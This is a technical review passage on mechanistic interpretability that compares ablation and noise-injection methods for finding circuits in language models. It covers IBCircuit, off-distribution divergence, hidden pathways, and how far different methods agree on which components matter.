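- With a hard concrete mask, the circuits for Greater-Than scored better on the probability of right years when they had fewer than about 45 heads. With more heads, the original version did better.

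The first result is surprising for a method named after the information bottleneck. Without a penalty on information, the best solution is to set every λ to 1, which gives no ranking. Training probably stopped well before that, so the ranking may have reflected which λ values rose fastest. If so, much of the method's success on IOI comes from training with noise rather than from the penalty.

The comparison with the hard concrete mask is the closest to a direct test of noise against soft masks, but the paper doesn't make clear whether that variant dropped the noise or only changed how it chose λ. Bian and colleagues give little weight to the variant's advantage in small circuits, because at that size every method's output is far from the normal one. That is a fair point, but researchers usually want small circuits, and the hand-made circuit for IOI has only 26 heads.

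The largest model in the paper, GPT-2 XL, has 1.5 billion parameters and about 2.2 million connections. On IOI, IBCircuit had a higher logit difference than EAP with 30,000 to 70,000 connections, roughly 1.3% to 3.1% of the total.

### An outside test, and larger models

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, a software library for finding and testing circuits, give an independent comparison. They ran six search methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, including the MLP blocks as well as the heads, and dropped the lowest-ranked 30% of components. These are the results for four of the methods (EAP-IG is a version of EAP that averages gradients over several steps between the corrupted and the clean input):

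| Method | Score with corrupted activations | Score with zero ablation | Known heads in the top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 |

In the first two columns, 1 means the circuit fully reproduces the network's logit difference. The last column counts how many of 15 heads from the hand-made circuit each method ranked among its top 15 components.

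IBCircuit is well behind the gradient methods here, on the task where it did best in its own paper. The two studies aren't strictly comparable. Seth and colleagues used their own implementation and one random seed, and say they don't mean to establish a general ranking. ACDC's low score comes partly from forcing its variable set of connections into a fixed number of components. Still, the results suggest that IBCircuit may miss heads on a new task that a careful manual study would find.

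Seth and colleagues also used IBCircuit on newer models. They searched Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for the neurons behind its refusals of harmful requests, using only clean prompts. The circuit gave the right response a probability of 0.90, compared with 0.87 for the full model, though it kept 70% of the neurons.

They also tested a model larger than GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has about 3 billion parameters. They removed 30% of it according to each method's ranking and measured its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The model kept 98.6% of its original accuracy with IBCircuit's ranking, 57.1% with EAP-IG's, and 51.9% with a random one. Taylor pruning, a standard method for shrinking networks, did slightly better than IBCircuit, at 102.7%.

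However, the pruned model became much worse at predicting other text. Its perplexity on Wikipedia articles, a measure of how badly it predicts each next token, rose from 11 to 156, while pruning by EAP-IG's ranking raised it to 35.5. This is roughly what one would expect from a search that penalizes all information and rewards only what one task needs. The result comes from a single run on one task, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

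Seth and colleagues' implementation trains all the weights on a single batch and needs more memory as the model grows, which makes it hard to use on much larger models. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests a learned mask without noise on a benchmark called MIB+. On the eight tasks with complete results, its circuits scored between 4.0 and 8.3, compared with 0.9 to 1.6 for a version without the learning and about 0.3 for random choices.

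## Do the methods push the network into states it never meets?

Every method so far puts a value into the network that the network didn't compute from the current input. Each rests on its own assumption about why this shouldn't distort the results much:

| Method | Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero is a neutral output for the component | The component's usual output is far from zero |
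| Mean ablation | The average is a typical output | The outputs cluster on either side of the average |
| Optimal ablation | An unfamiliar value is acceptable if the network's answer barely changes | The network reaches that answer by an unusual route |
| Resample ablation | A value the component really outputs is safe, whatever the other components are doing | The value conflicts with what they output |
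| Counterfactual ablation | A closely matched edit keeps such conflicts small | Other components also carry what the edit changed |
| Fixed noise on the input | Noise hides the words but later layers still work normally | The noisy embeddings disrupt later layers in other ways |
| Learned noise | Noise with the usual mean and variance can stand in for a real signal | The real signal has structure that the mean and variance don't describe |

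Whether zero is close to a unit's average activation can depend on the network. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares zero and mean ablation of the 1% of units most involved in grammar. In models from five families, including Llama and Mistral, the average activations were within about a thousandth of zero, and the damage from the two ablations correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, where the averages are often well away from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. Because these methods are usually tested on GPT-2, zero ablation may look worse than it would in many newer models.

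### A component that outputs 9 or 11

The head in the earlier example outputs 9 for one kind of sentence and 11 for another, equally often. Suppose a later component, the reader, subtracts 10 from this output, so it normally gets −1 or +1. The error of a replacement is the squared difference between the value the reader gets and the value it would normally get, averaged over sentences.

- With zero ablation, the reader always gets −10. The error is 9² = 81 for one kind of sentence and 11² = 121 for the other, or 101 on average.
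- With mean ablation, it gets 0 and is always off by 1, so the error is 1.
- With resample ablation, it gets the right value half the time and is off by 2 otherwise, so the error is 2.
- With Gaussian noise of mean 10 and standard deviation 1, the error is also 2. Half of it comes from losing the signal and half from the randomness of the noise.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) helps explain why zero ablation does so badly. It treats each replacement as a dose of the component's own signal, where +1 is the normal signal for the current input, −1 is the signal for the opposite input and 0 is halfway between. If the component's two outputs have midpoint m and differ by Δ, zero ablation gives a dose of size 2m/Δ. Here that is 2 × 10/2 = 10, so zeroing the head sends ten times the signal for the "9" kind of sentence, whichever kind the input is.

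Mean ablation gives a dose of 2(m − mean)/Δ, which is zero only if the head's mean output over the reference inputs equals the midpoint m. If the reference inputs are web text, the mean might be 2, which would make the dose 8. So mean ablation with an unsuitable reference set can be almost as extreme as zero ablation.

Resampling generally causes a larger error than mean ablation, as it does in this example. Replacing an activation with the mean changes it by its own deviation from the mean. Replacing it with another input's activation changes it by the difference between two such deviations, which is typically √2 times as large. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* reports the consequence in an image model with 12 blocks, where resampling did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven blocks and significantly less in none.

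Mean ablation looks best so far when judged by error, but the error measures how much a replacement changes the reader's output, not whether the replacement is off-distribution. The head never outputs 10, and the reader handled it correctly only because subtraction works the same way on every number.

Now add a dormant path that switches on only when the head's output is between 9.5 and 10.5, and then adds 5 to the reader's result. It makes no difference on ordinary sentences, but it changes the comparison:

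| Replacement | How often the path switches on | Error without the path | Error with the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Never | 101 | 101 |
| The mean | Always | 1 | 26 |
| Matched Gaussian noise | 38% of the time | 2 | 11.6 |
| The head's output on another input | Never | 2 | 2 |
| The best constant | Never | 1 | 1.25 |

Without the path, the best constant is the mean. With it, the best constant is at the edge of the zone, at 9.5 or 10.5, where the reader is off by 0.5 for one kind of sentence and by 1.5 for the other. Both are still values that the head never outputs. Optimal ablation avoids the path here only because the path does harm. In a larger network, where a dormant path might carry signals from other components, the search could just as well settle on a value that switches the path on, if that improved the answer.

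### When matched noise doesn't match

Noise with a component's own mean and variance sounds like a safe replacement, but IBCircuit's mixture, λh + (1 − λ)ε, has less variance than either the signal or the noise. If the two are independent and each has variance σ², the variance of the mixture is

(λ² + (1 − λ)²) × σ²

At λ = 0.5, the mixture has half the natural variance. For the head above, the mixed values cluster around the middle and fall in the dormant zone 48% of the time, compared with 38% for pure noise. Keeping half of the real signal therefore makes the dormant path more likely to switch on.

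A simple fix for this flaw is to write both the activation and the noise as deviations from the mean and weight the noise by √(1 − λ²) instead of 1 − λ, which keeps the variance at σ² for every λ. For Gaussian activations, this would also remove the overestimate in IBCircuit's average penalty, which would become −½ ln(1 − λ²), the exact amount of information that gets through.

The other limit concerns correlations. The noise is independent for each number in an activation, while the numbers in a real activation tend to vary together. Take two numbers with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. They nearly always rise and fall together, so (1, 1) is an ordinary pair and (1, −1) a very strange one, although both are equally far from the mean. The Mahalanobis distance captures this by adjusting for variances and correlations. For these two numbers, its square is

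D² = (x² − 1.8xy + y²) / 0.19

which is about 1 for the pair (1, 1) and 20 for (1, −1). Natural pairs have an average D² of 2. For independent noise with the same variances, the average is 2/0.19, or about 10.5.

A researcher could also draw noise with the right correlations, which would bring the average back to 2. But a Gaussian is most likely to produce values near its mean, and a head that outputs only 9 or 11 never produces those values.

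### Real activations in unreal combinations

Resampling solves the problem for a single component, since every replacement is a value the component really produced. It doesn't solve it for the network as a whole. Suppose the two correlated numbers are the outputs of two different components:

| What the researcher replaces | Average D² for the pair |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| Both, with their outputs on the same unrelated input | 2 |
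| One, with its mean | 5.3 |
| One, with its output on an unrelated input | 10.5 |
| One, with matched noise | 10.5 |

By this measure, resampling one component produces combinations as unusual as those produced by noise, and more unusual than those produced by mean ablation. A matched edit should produce less unusual combinations to the extent that it leaves the shared signal unchanged.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove a more general result about mixing real activations. Their simplest case is an activation of two numbers whose natural values fill a circle of radius r:

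1. Take one activation at the right-hand edge of the circle, at (r, 0) from the centre, and another at the top, at (0, r).
2. Patch them together by keeping the first number of one and the second number of the other. The result is (r, r).
3. Its distance from the centre is √(r² + r²) = r√2, so it lies about 41% beyond the edge of the circle.

They then show that almost any other shape has the same problem. Such mixing always stays inside a convex region (one without dents or holes) only if the region is a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. In such a box, each activation can take any of its usual values regardless of the others, which isn't true of correlated activations.

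The proof applies directly to patching individual neurons. When a component's whole output is patched in from another input, that output is a real activation, so the proof matters only for the combined activation of several components. The proof shows only that some mixtures leave the natural region. Experiments are needed to find out how many do and whether the network responds badly to them.

Grant and colleagues measured divergence for three kinds of intervention in language models:

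- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two groups' average activations, to move an activation from one group towards the other.
- Sparse autoencoders rebuild an activation from a small number of learned features, and the rebuilt version replaces the original.
- Boundless DAS (distributed alignment search) learns which directions in the activations carry a particular variable, then swaps the activity along those directions between two inputs.

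Grant and colleagues compared the altered activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points in one set would have to move to turn it into the other. All three interventions produced activations that were further from the natural set than a second set of natural activations was. They stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods or their results.

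They did not measure zero, mean, resample, counterfactual or optimal ablation, or either kind of noise injection. For noise, they cite the disturbed attention patterns that Zhang and Nanda saw. Their results therefore show that the worry is realistic, but can't be used to rank the methods compared here.

Staying close to ordinary states also limits what researchers can learn. Kadu and colleagues point out that patching one component at a time takes the network through a narrow range of states, so it can't distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions in all of them. Across 185 runs in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, they used each connection to estimate an interaction that patching one site at a time would probably miss. Patching both sites together made that interaction over ten times more visible in 171 of the runs. An unusual combination can therefore provide the test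 a researcher needs, as long as the network handles it with its ordinary computations.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues separate harmless from pernicious divergence. The clearest harmless case is a change that later layers ignore. A later computation f ignores a change v if f(h + v) = f(h) for every natural activation h, however far h + v is from anything natural. For example, if a later layer uses only the sign of a number, changing that number from 2 to 7 could create a combination that never occurs naturally without affecting the layer's output.

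Pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but affects the output under the intervention. The dormant path above is one example. Grant and colleagues construct another in a tiny network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. The network has three hidden units and outputs A if any of them is active. Natural inputs from class A activate the first or second unit, and those from class B activate none.

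A researcher now adds the average difference between the classes to an activation from class B, expecting the answer to change to A, and it does. But for one of the two class B inputs, the only unit active after the change is the third, which is inactive on every natural input. The experiment appears to confirm that the researcher has found how the network recognises class A, even though for that input the network reached the answer through a mechanism it never uses on natural inputs.

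A researcher can also miss the harm by testing only contexts where it doesn't appear. In an extended version of the same network, the altered activation gives the expected answer in some contexts but makes the network predict a third class in others. Grant and colleagues recommend repeating interventions in varied contexts, though no one can test them all.

Divergence is a problem for someone who uses ablation to find the parts behind a behaviour, because damage done through a hidden pathway isn't evidence that the ablated component matters. It may not be a problem for someone who wants to show only that a certain vector can control the output, whichever route the network takes.

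### Training interventions to stay closer to normal

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training of DAS. The counterfactual latent loss pulls each altered activation h′ towards a target t, the average of natural activations that have the values the intervention is meant to produce:

extra loss = ½ × (squared distance between h′ and t) − ½ × (cosine similarity of h′ and t)

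A weight sets how much reducing the divergence counts relative to the original goal of getting the right counterfactual answer. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, small values of this weight reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy.

They also tried a version that applies only to the directions carrying the variables of interest, on artificial activations with ten classes. The new loss reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy went from 0.997 to 0.9988. The learned directions also transferred better to classes left out of training. Across 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in how well they transferred.

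These results suggest that reducing divergence has practical benefits. But the second experiment used a very simple setting, and neither experiment shows that hidden pathways had been causing problems. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that less divergence doesn't guarantee fewer hidden pathways.

The remedy also works only for methods with something to train. Zero, mean and resample ablation have no adjustable part, but a researcher could add a similar term when searching for an optimal constant or for retention weights. The result would depend on the target chosen for that term. In the example of the head, pulling the constant towards the average of all natural outputs would bring it back to 10 and switch on the dormant path. Restricting the constant to values that the head actually outputs would give 9 or 11, with an error of 2 instead of 1.25.

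Grant and colleagues mention another safeguard, projecting an altered activation back into the region spanned by natural ones. This works in their three-unit network but wouldn't help with the head, because 10 already lies between 9 and 11.

### Can a distance check catch the harmful cases?

*reward-lens*, the library for studying reward models, has a built-in check for divergence. It fits a Gaussian to each component's activations on clean inputs, then computes the Mahalanobis distance of each patched activation from that Gaussian. The check works with these thresholds:

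- A distance above 2 counts as divergent.
- A divergent patch is pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in reward between the two answers, and harmless otherwise.
- The reliability score is 1 minus the share of components with pernicious patches. The check flags a run if this score is below 0.7.

The distance threshold of 2 is far too low for activations with thousands of dimensions. About 95% of natural values lie within that distance for a single Gaussian variable, but the average squared distance equals the number of dimensions. Each component in the reward models that the paper studies outputs 4,096 numbers, so a typical natural activation has a distance of about √4096 = 64. Taken literally, the rule would flag practically every natural activation but pass a mean-ablated one, whose distance is exactly 0. The threshold would have to be around 65 to flag about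 5% of natural Gaussian activations.

If nearly everything counts as divergent, "pernicious" just means "has a large effect". The reliability score would then fall whenever many components matter. With the 64 components in these models, 20 large effects would bring it below 0.7. The paper's experiments don't use the check, so they don't show how it performs in practice. The paper also cites Grant and colleagues as showing that a "non-trivial fraction" of large patching effects are spurious, but they measured how far activations diverge, not how often this misleads anyone.

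Other distance measures can be too lenient. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses steering, patching and mean ablation to study where the Gemma 3 model stores its confidence in an answer. It checks whether these interventions stay within the natural distribution by comparing the altered activations with the originals. The cosine similarity was above 0.99 for all of them, and vector lengths changed by at most about 10%.

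This may not be reassuring, because activations from different questions already had cosine similarities of 0.997 to 1.000. Cosine similarity barely separates these natural activations, so it may also miss an unnatural one. For example, if one number in a vector is always 1,000 and another is either 9 or 11, setting the second to zero creates a vector that never occurs naturally, yet its cosine similarity to the original stays above 0.9999.

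A comparison between neighbouring tokens in the same study is more convincing. At layer 25, the disturbance was about equally large at the line break after the answer and at the next token. Patching the line break restored 24.3% of the model's original confidence, while patching the next token restored none. If general disruption caused the effect, patching the next token should have produced it too. The comparison rules out this simplest artefact, but not a hidden pathway that only one position can activate.

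In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance can identify pernicious cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the pathways switch on only when a signal exceeds the highest value it reaches on any of the test prompts, so they don't affect normal behaviour. They reran each intervention with the pathways turned off to see which successes depended on them.

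Liu and Chen then measured how often a success that depended on a planted pathway got a higher distance score than a genuine one, where 50% is no better than guessing. For the distance to the nearest natural activation, this happened between 20% and 62% of the time, depending on the model, task and type of pathway. When the task was to choose between "he" and "she", it was below 50% for every model, so the misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. They think this is because a planted pathway can change the answer after a small, ordinary-looking change, while the network's own mechanism often needs a larger one. The results for the Mahalanobis distance were inconsistent, ranging from 28% to 82%.

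Their own test reruns the intervention while holding each later MLP neuron within the range it has on natural inputs that lead to the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. When a planted pathway pushed neurons outside their usual ranges, the test scored 82% to 100%. It did much worse, at 39% to 70% in the three larger models, when all neurons stayed within their ranges and only the combination of their values was unusual.

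In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their usual ranges, and the figure was 0.0% for patching a whole activation from a matched prompt. This is encouraging for counterfactual patching, but when Liu and Chen ran the same test on planted pathways made of unusual combinations, it detected at most 2.6% of the misleading successes.

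Liu and Chen also found that optimisation steers methods towards hidden pathways. When they trained DAS on the pronoun task with the more visible kinds of pathway present, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on them. Optimal ablation is less vulnerable to this because it substitutes a constant, which can't carry information about the input, but it also searches for the value that gives the best output. Liu and Chen didn't test optimal ablation, zero ablation, mean ablation or noise.

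### Measuring every method on the same components

The missing experiment is to apply all the methods to the same components on the same inputs and measure how far each moves the network from its natural states. The heads of GPT-2 small on the IOI task would be a convenient place to start. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) has already applied zero, mean, resample and matched Gaussian replacements to them to find backup heads, so the extra work would mostly be adding optimal constants, matched edits and partial noise, and recording more than the output.

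For each method, the researcher would save the replacement and the activations of later components. As Kadu and colleagues note, the experimenter chooses what to write into one head, but the network determines how later heads respond. The researcher would then compare these activations with those from a separate set of ordinary sentences, using a second ordinary set as the baseline. A resampled activation can be far from its value in the normal run and still be natural, so measuring that distance, as the DINO register study did for several replacements, isn't enough.

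The distances should be reported with a version of Liu and Chen's test, which would measure how much of each method's damage disappears when later neurons have to stay within their usual ranges. If most of the damage from zeroing a head disappeared but most of the damage from resampling remained, the case against zeroing would be much stronger. If similar shares of the damage disappeared for both methods, the choice between them would have to depend on something else, such as what information each one removes.

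## Do the methods pick the same components?

Suppose two researchers score the 156 components of GPT-2 small on the same task, one with zero ablation and the other with mean ablation. Their results can agree on the size of the effects, the order of the components, or which few components score highest. Claims about circuits mostly depend on which components score highest, and a correlation over all 156 is a poor measure of whether the two methods agree on those.

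Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

- If one ranking exchanges places 1–10 with places 11–20 and leaves the rest alone, the correlation is 0.997, although the two top tens have no component in common.
- If both rankings have the same top ten in the same order and the other 146 components are in random order, the correlation is only about 0.18.

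### Agreement with matched edits on the IOI task

In their 2024 paper, Li and Janson ranked the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the IOI task under six kinds of ablation. They then correlated each ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation:

| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Typical effect (optimal ablation = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 9.0 |
| Mean over IOI sentences | 0.825 | 3.0 |
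| Output on a random IOI sentence | 0.828 | 5.6 |
| Mean over edited sentences | 0.833 | 3.2 |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 1 |
| Output on a matched edit | 1 | 1.1 |

Resample ablation typically does almost twice as much damage as mean ablation, yet their rankings of components agree equally well with the counterfactual ranking. So methods can differ a lot in how much damage they do without differing much in how they rank components. Zero ablation differs from the other methods in both damage and ranking.

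The table doesn't show how well the other methods agree with each other. If these are Spearman correlations, the rankings from mean and resample ablation could correlate anywhere from 0.37 to 1, and those from zero and optimal ablation anywhere from 0.20 to 0.88.

The comparison also doesn't show which ranking is right. Li and Janson used counterfactual ablation as the reference because they think it may be the best of the earlier measures when a good matched edit exists. But counterfactual and optimal ablation both largely preserve a signal that is the same in every IOI sentence, while zero ablation removes it. Some of the gap between 0.590 and 0.907 may therefore arise because zero ablation measures something different, not because it measures the same thing badly.

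### Five heads for arithmetic

For larger models, the evidence is mostly about size. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that Llama-3.1-8B needs for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They zeroed about 20 of the model's 1,024 heads at random, measured its accuracy, and repeated this 100 times. They then estimated each head's contribution using a regression that assumes only a few heads matter.

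Zeroing the top five heads lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 40.6 percentage points, and replacing them with their means lowered it by 36.3. The 4.3-point difference is smaller than the standard deviations across runs (6.8 and 5.9), so it doesn't mean much. On a set of plain arithmetic questions the drops were 60.2 and 55.4 points, and on general benchmarks each method caused a drop of 1.0 point. Zeroing five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by only about 6 points.

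This is good evidence that the damage isn't an artefact of zeroing. But Bair and colleagues chose the five heads by zero ablation, so the comparison can't show whether a search with mean ablation would have found the same ones.

Two searches can choose different heads even when both use zero ablation. Bair and colleagues also zeroed each of the 1,024 heads by itself and compared the resulting list with the regression's. With 100 measurements, the regression found on average a third of the top five heads from the one-by-one search, and with 300 it found just over half. The choice hardly affected how much accuracy fell, though. In one comparison, zeroing the top five heads from the one-by-one search lowered accuracy by 47.9 points, and zeroing the regression's top five lowered it by 48.4.

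This is probably because most of the damage comes from two heads, which account for a 35-point drop by themselves. Earlier research had linked both to arithmetic, with one tending to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. The other heads in a "top five" matter much less, so small errors determine which ones are included.

### Six replacements for the same two components

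Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, compared more replacements on the same components. They gave GPT-2 small factual prompts such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" and divided the network into 24 groups, one for the attention heads of each layer and one for each MLP block. They replaced a group's output at the last token only, and scored the effect as

score = average of (normal logit difference − altered logit difference)² / (2 × variance of the normal logit difference)

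Their main replacement was the group's output on another factual prompt, which they chose from the ten most similar in logit difference and in how much each layer contributes to the answer. For the two groups they studied most closely, the scores were:

| Replacement | First MLP block | Attention in the tenth layer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output on a similar factual prompt | 0.181 | 0.044 | 4.1 |
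| Output on a random factual prompt | 0.202 | 0.048 | 4.2 |
| Output on an IOI sentence | 0.196 | 0.083 | 2.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.101 | 0.033 | 3.1 |
| Mean | 0.103 | 0.027 | 3.8 |
| Zero | 0.078 | 0.009 | about 9 |

(The last two rows come from a rerun in which the swap scores were slightly lower, at 0.170 and 0.038. The zero scores follow from the published differences between swapping and zeroing.)

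The first MLP block scores higher in every row. It also comes first among all 24 groups under swapping, mean ablation and zero ablation. The noise experiment covers only these two groups, but their order is the same. Few other experiments have applied noise directly to a component alongside ablations.

Agreement is weaker further down the ranking. Under mean ablation, the attention group is second at 0.027 and the last MLP block is third at 0.020, but their confidence intervals overlap. The paper is also inconsistent about the ranking under swapping. In one passage, the top three are identical across three random seeds, but in an appendix, the second and third places change between seeds.

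Guo and colleagues infer a component's role from whether swapping or zeroing it does more damage. If swapping does more, they infer that the component carries content specific to the prompt. If zeroing does more, they infer that the network mainly needs the component to be present. For the first MLP block, swapping does more damage on factual prompts (a difference of +0.103), but zeroing does more on IOI (−0.122).

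They repeated the factual comparison with mean ablation instead of zero ablation, and the differences were still positive. This adds little support, because their linear model implies that swapping always does at least as much damage as mean ablation, whatever the component's role. The head that outputs 9 or 11 was an example of this.

### The score can matter more than the replacement

The same paper reports that zero ablation ranks the first MLP block ninth of 24, not first. Both results can be true because they seem to use different scores. The appendix defines a zero-ablation ranking by the average fall in the logit difference, whereas the table's scores average the squared change. If removing a group raises the logit difference by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the others, the average fall is 0 but the average squared change is 4.

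The published figures support this explanation. Apart from the first MLP block, no group scores above 0.044 under swapping, and no group scores more than 0.007 higher under zeroing than under swapping. The other groups can therefore score at most 0.051 under zeroing, which is below the block's 0.078.

Guo and colleagues tested the practical consequences by keeping only the top-ranked groups and zeroing the rest at the last token:

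| Ranking | Logit difference kept with two groups | Accuracy with two groups | Accuracy with eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping, squared change | 78.5% | 70.0% | 81.6% |
| Zeroing, average fall | 26.4% | 57.4% | 81.4% |
| Random | 26.7% | 59.5% | 67.7% |

With two groups, the zero-ablation ranking did no better than chance, but with eight the rankings were almost equally accurate. The paper presents this as an advantage of swapping over zeroing. However, the two rankings also differ in how they average over prompts, and zeroing scored by the squared change would also have ranked the first MLP block highest. A fair comparison would use the same score for both and change only the replacement.

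The way researchers add up contributions can change a list even more. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) counts how many components a single prediction depends on, where a component is one unit of an MLP block or one channel of an attention head. Some contributions raise the logit of the predicted token and others lower it. If these total +100 and −90, the net is 10 and the absolute total is 190. A few large positive contributions could cover 90% of the net, but covering 90% of the absolute total would take far more components. Oskin measured dozens of components per prediction when counting against the net, and between 3,000 and 200,000 when counting against the absolute total.

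The components a method picks also depend on the question being asked. In a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, Oskin found that 53 components carry 90% of a typical prediction's net, that removing 13 is enough to change the answer, and that 8 can produce the answer when every other component at that position is set to zero. Eight random components did not produce it in any of 115 predictions. All three numbers describe the same predictions, so two papers could use the same replacement, report very different lists, and both be right.

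Automatic searches for circuits show something similar. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) ran the gradient method EAP-IG on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, changing one or more settings at a time. They compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

On Greater-Than, the task about years, the circuits found with mean ablation and with corrupted activations had 28 and 16 edges and an index of 0.571. That is 16/28, the highest index possible for circuits of those sizes, so all 16 edges of the smaller circuit must also be in the larger one. On subject–verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are", for example), the circuits had 24 and 25 edges and an index of 0.960, or 24/25, so the larger circuit again contained the smaller one. In both cases, the choice of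 replacement changed how many edges passed the cutoff but did not swap some edges for others.

Other settings did change which edges were chosen. When Méloux and colleagues kept the corrupted activations but took the median of each edge's scores over inputs instead of the sum, the Greater-Than circuit had 10 edges. Its index with the 28-edge circuit was 0.086, which means the two shared 3 edges. It therefore shared at most 3 with the 16-edge circuit, which also used corrupted activations. Using a separate mean for each token position gave a 33-edge circuit that shared 14 edges with the 28-edge one.

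The IOI results were worse. The circuits had only 6 or 7 edges, and those found using the ordinary mean and corrupted activations each shared just 2 edges with the one found using position-specific means. But these circuits gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of inputs, and the agreement circuits on at least 73%. Comparing the edges of circuits that don't work is not very informative. The Greater-Than comparison is more meaningful because the first two circuits differed from the model on about 20% of inputs.

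### How much of the disagreement is sampling error?

Every score is an average over a limited set of inputs, so a second set would give a slightly different ranking even with the same method. Méloux and colleagues patched every edge of GPT-2 small on each input separately to measure how much an edge's effect varies between inputs. The standard deviation was often about half the mean. With EAP, which estimates the effects from gradients, it often exceeded the mean.

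Averaging over inputs reduces this variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 inputs has a standard error of 5% of the mean. That is too small to make a weak component rank above a strong one, but it can change the order of components near a cutoff. Suppose the tenth component has a true effect of 0.50 and the eleventh 0.48. If their errors are independent, they will be ranked in the wrong order about 28% of the time, so the last members of a top-ten list can change often while the first few stay the same.

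Sampling error also limits how well two methods can correlate. If their errors are independent, then roughly

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

where a method's reliability is the correlation between its scores on two independent sets of inputs. Two methods with a reliability of 0.7 would correlate at only about 0.7 even if they measured exactly the same thing.

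This formula suggests that sampling error can't explain much of the low correlation for zero ablation on IOI. Counterfactual ablation correlates at 0.907 with optimal ablation, so optimal ablation's reliability must be at least 0.907², or 0.82. For sampling error alone to reduce a perfect correlation between zero and optimal ablation to 0.590, the reliability of zero ablation would have to be between 0.35 and 0.42. That is implausibly low for a method with such large effects, given how reliable optimal ablation must be on the same task. The calculation is rough, because the formula is meant for ordinary correlations, and scores measured on the same sentences may share errors.

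Sampling matters much more for whole circuits. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from each original by resampling with replacement, and ran the EAP-IG search on each one. The average Jaccard index between two of the resulting circuits, across models and tasks, was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges.

These figures give a baseline for the comparison of replacements in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct:

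| Task | Same method, resampled data | Same method, newly generated data | Mean ablation against corrupted activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.571 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.960 |

On both tasks, changing the data altered the circuit more than changing the replacement did. Without measuring the effect of changing the data, a researcher might easily conclude from an overlap of 0.571 between two ablation methods that the methods disagree. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. GPT-2 small's circuit for subject–verb agreement met this threshold, with an index of 1.00, but its circuit for IOI did not, with 0.67.

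Newly generated data gave more stable circuits than resampled data, which is odd because one would expect new data to produce at least as much variation. The circuits from resampled data were also worse on IOI, where they disagreed with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 69% of inputs, compared with 22% for those from new data. The two experiments may therefore have differed in more than the sampling, so the exact overlaps deserve some caution.

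Some of the variation between datasets comes from their mix of prompts, and more data would not remove it. In the factual-recall experiment, the first MLP block's score was 0.93 on prompts about who owns something and 0.57 on prompts about occupations, but at most 0.10 for half of the 22 relations tested. A dataset with fewer prompts about ownership would give a lower average score, however large it was. For this block, a score for each relation seems more useful than one average with a narrow confidence interval.

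Backup components can also make a search unstable. If either of two components is enough, a search may keep only one of them, and which one it keeps can depend on the search order or random seed. More data alone wouldn't solve this, because both of the possible circuits are correct, though incomplete. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, found that searching in both patching directions at once made circuits from different seeds more alike.

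The searches do agree on a broad region of the network. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, varying the data and several settings together. Only 464 of the network's 32,491 edges (1.4%) appeared in any circuit, but just 94 appeared in at least 30% of them. The most common edge, which runs from the second-last MLP block to the output, appeared in 91.5%.

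### Noise in the same comparison

Few of these comparisons include noise. Chen and colleagues define both zero ablation and "noise ablation", which replaces an activation with a draw from a fixed noise distribution, but their main experiments compare patching directions rather than kinds of replacement.

Méloux and colleagues tested nine noise strengths from 0.01 to 5 on GPT-2 small, but they added the noise to the token embeddings to create the corrupted inputs, much as in causal tracing. The overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its average, at a strength of about 0.2. They conclude that the circuit depends on the strength of the noise. That is probably true, but the peak mainly shows that the search is least consistent at that strength. Measuring the overlap between circuits found at different strengths would test the conclusion more directly.

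There is even less evidence about learned noise. The tests of IBCircuit compared it with other search methods and with heads that researchers had found by hand, so any difference could come from the noise, from training all the weights together or from the penalty on information. No published study appears to rank the same components under learned noise and under each of the main ablations.

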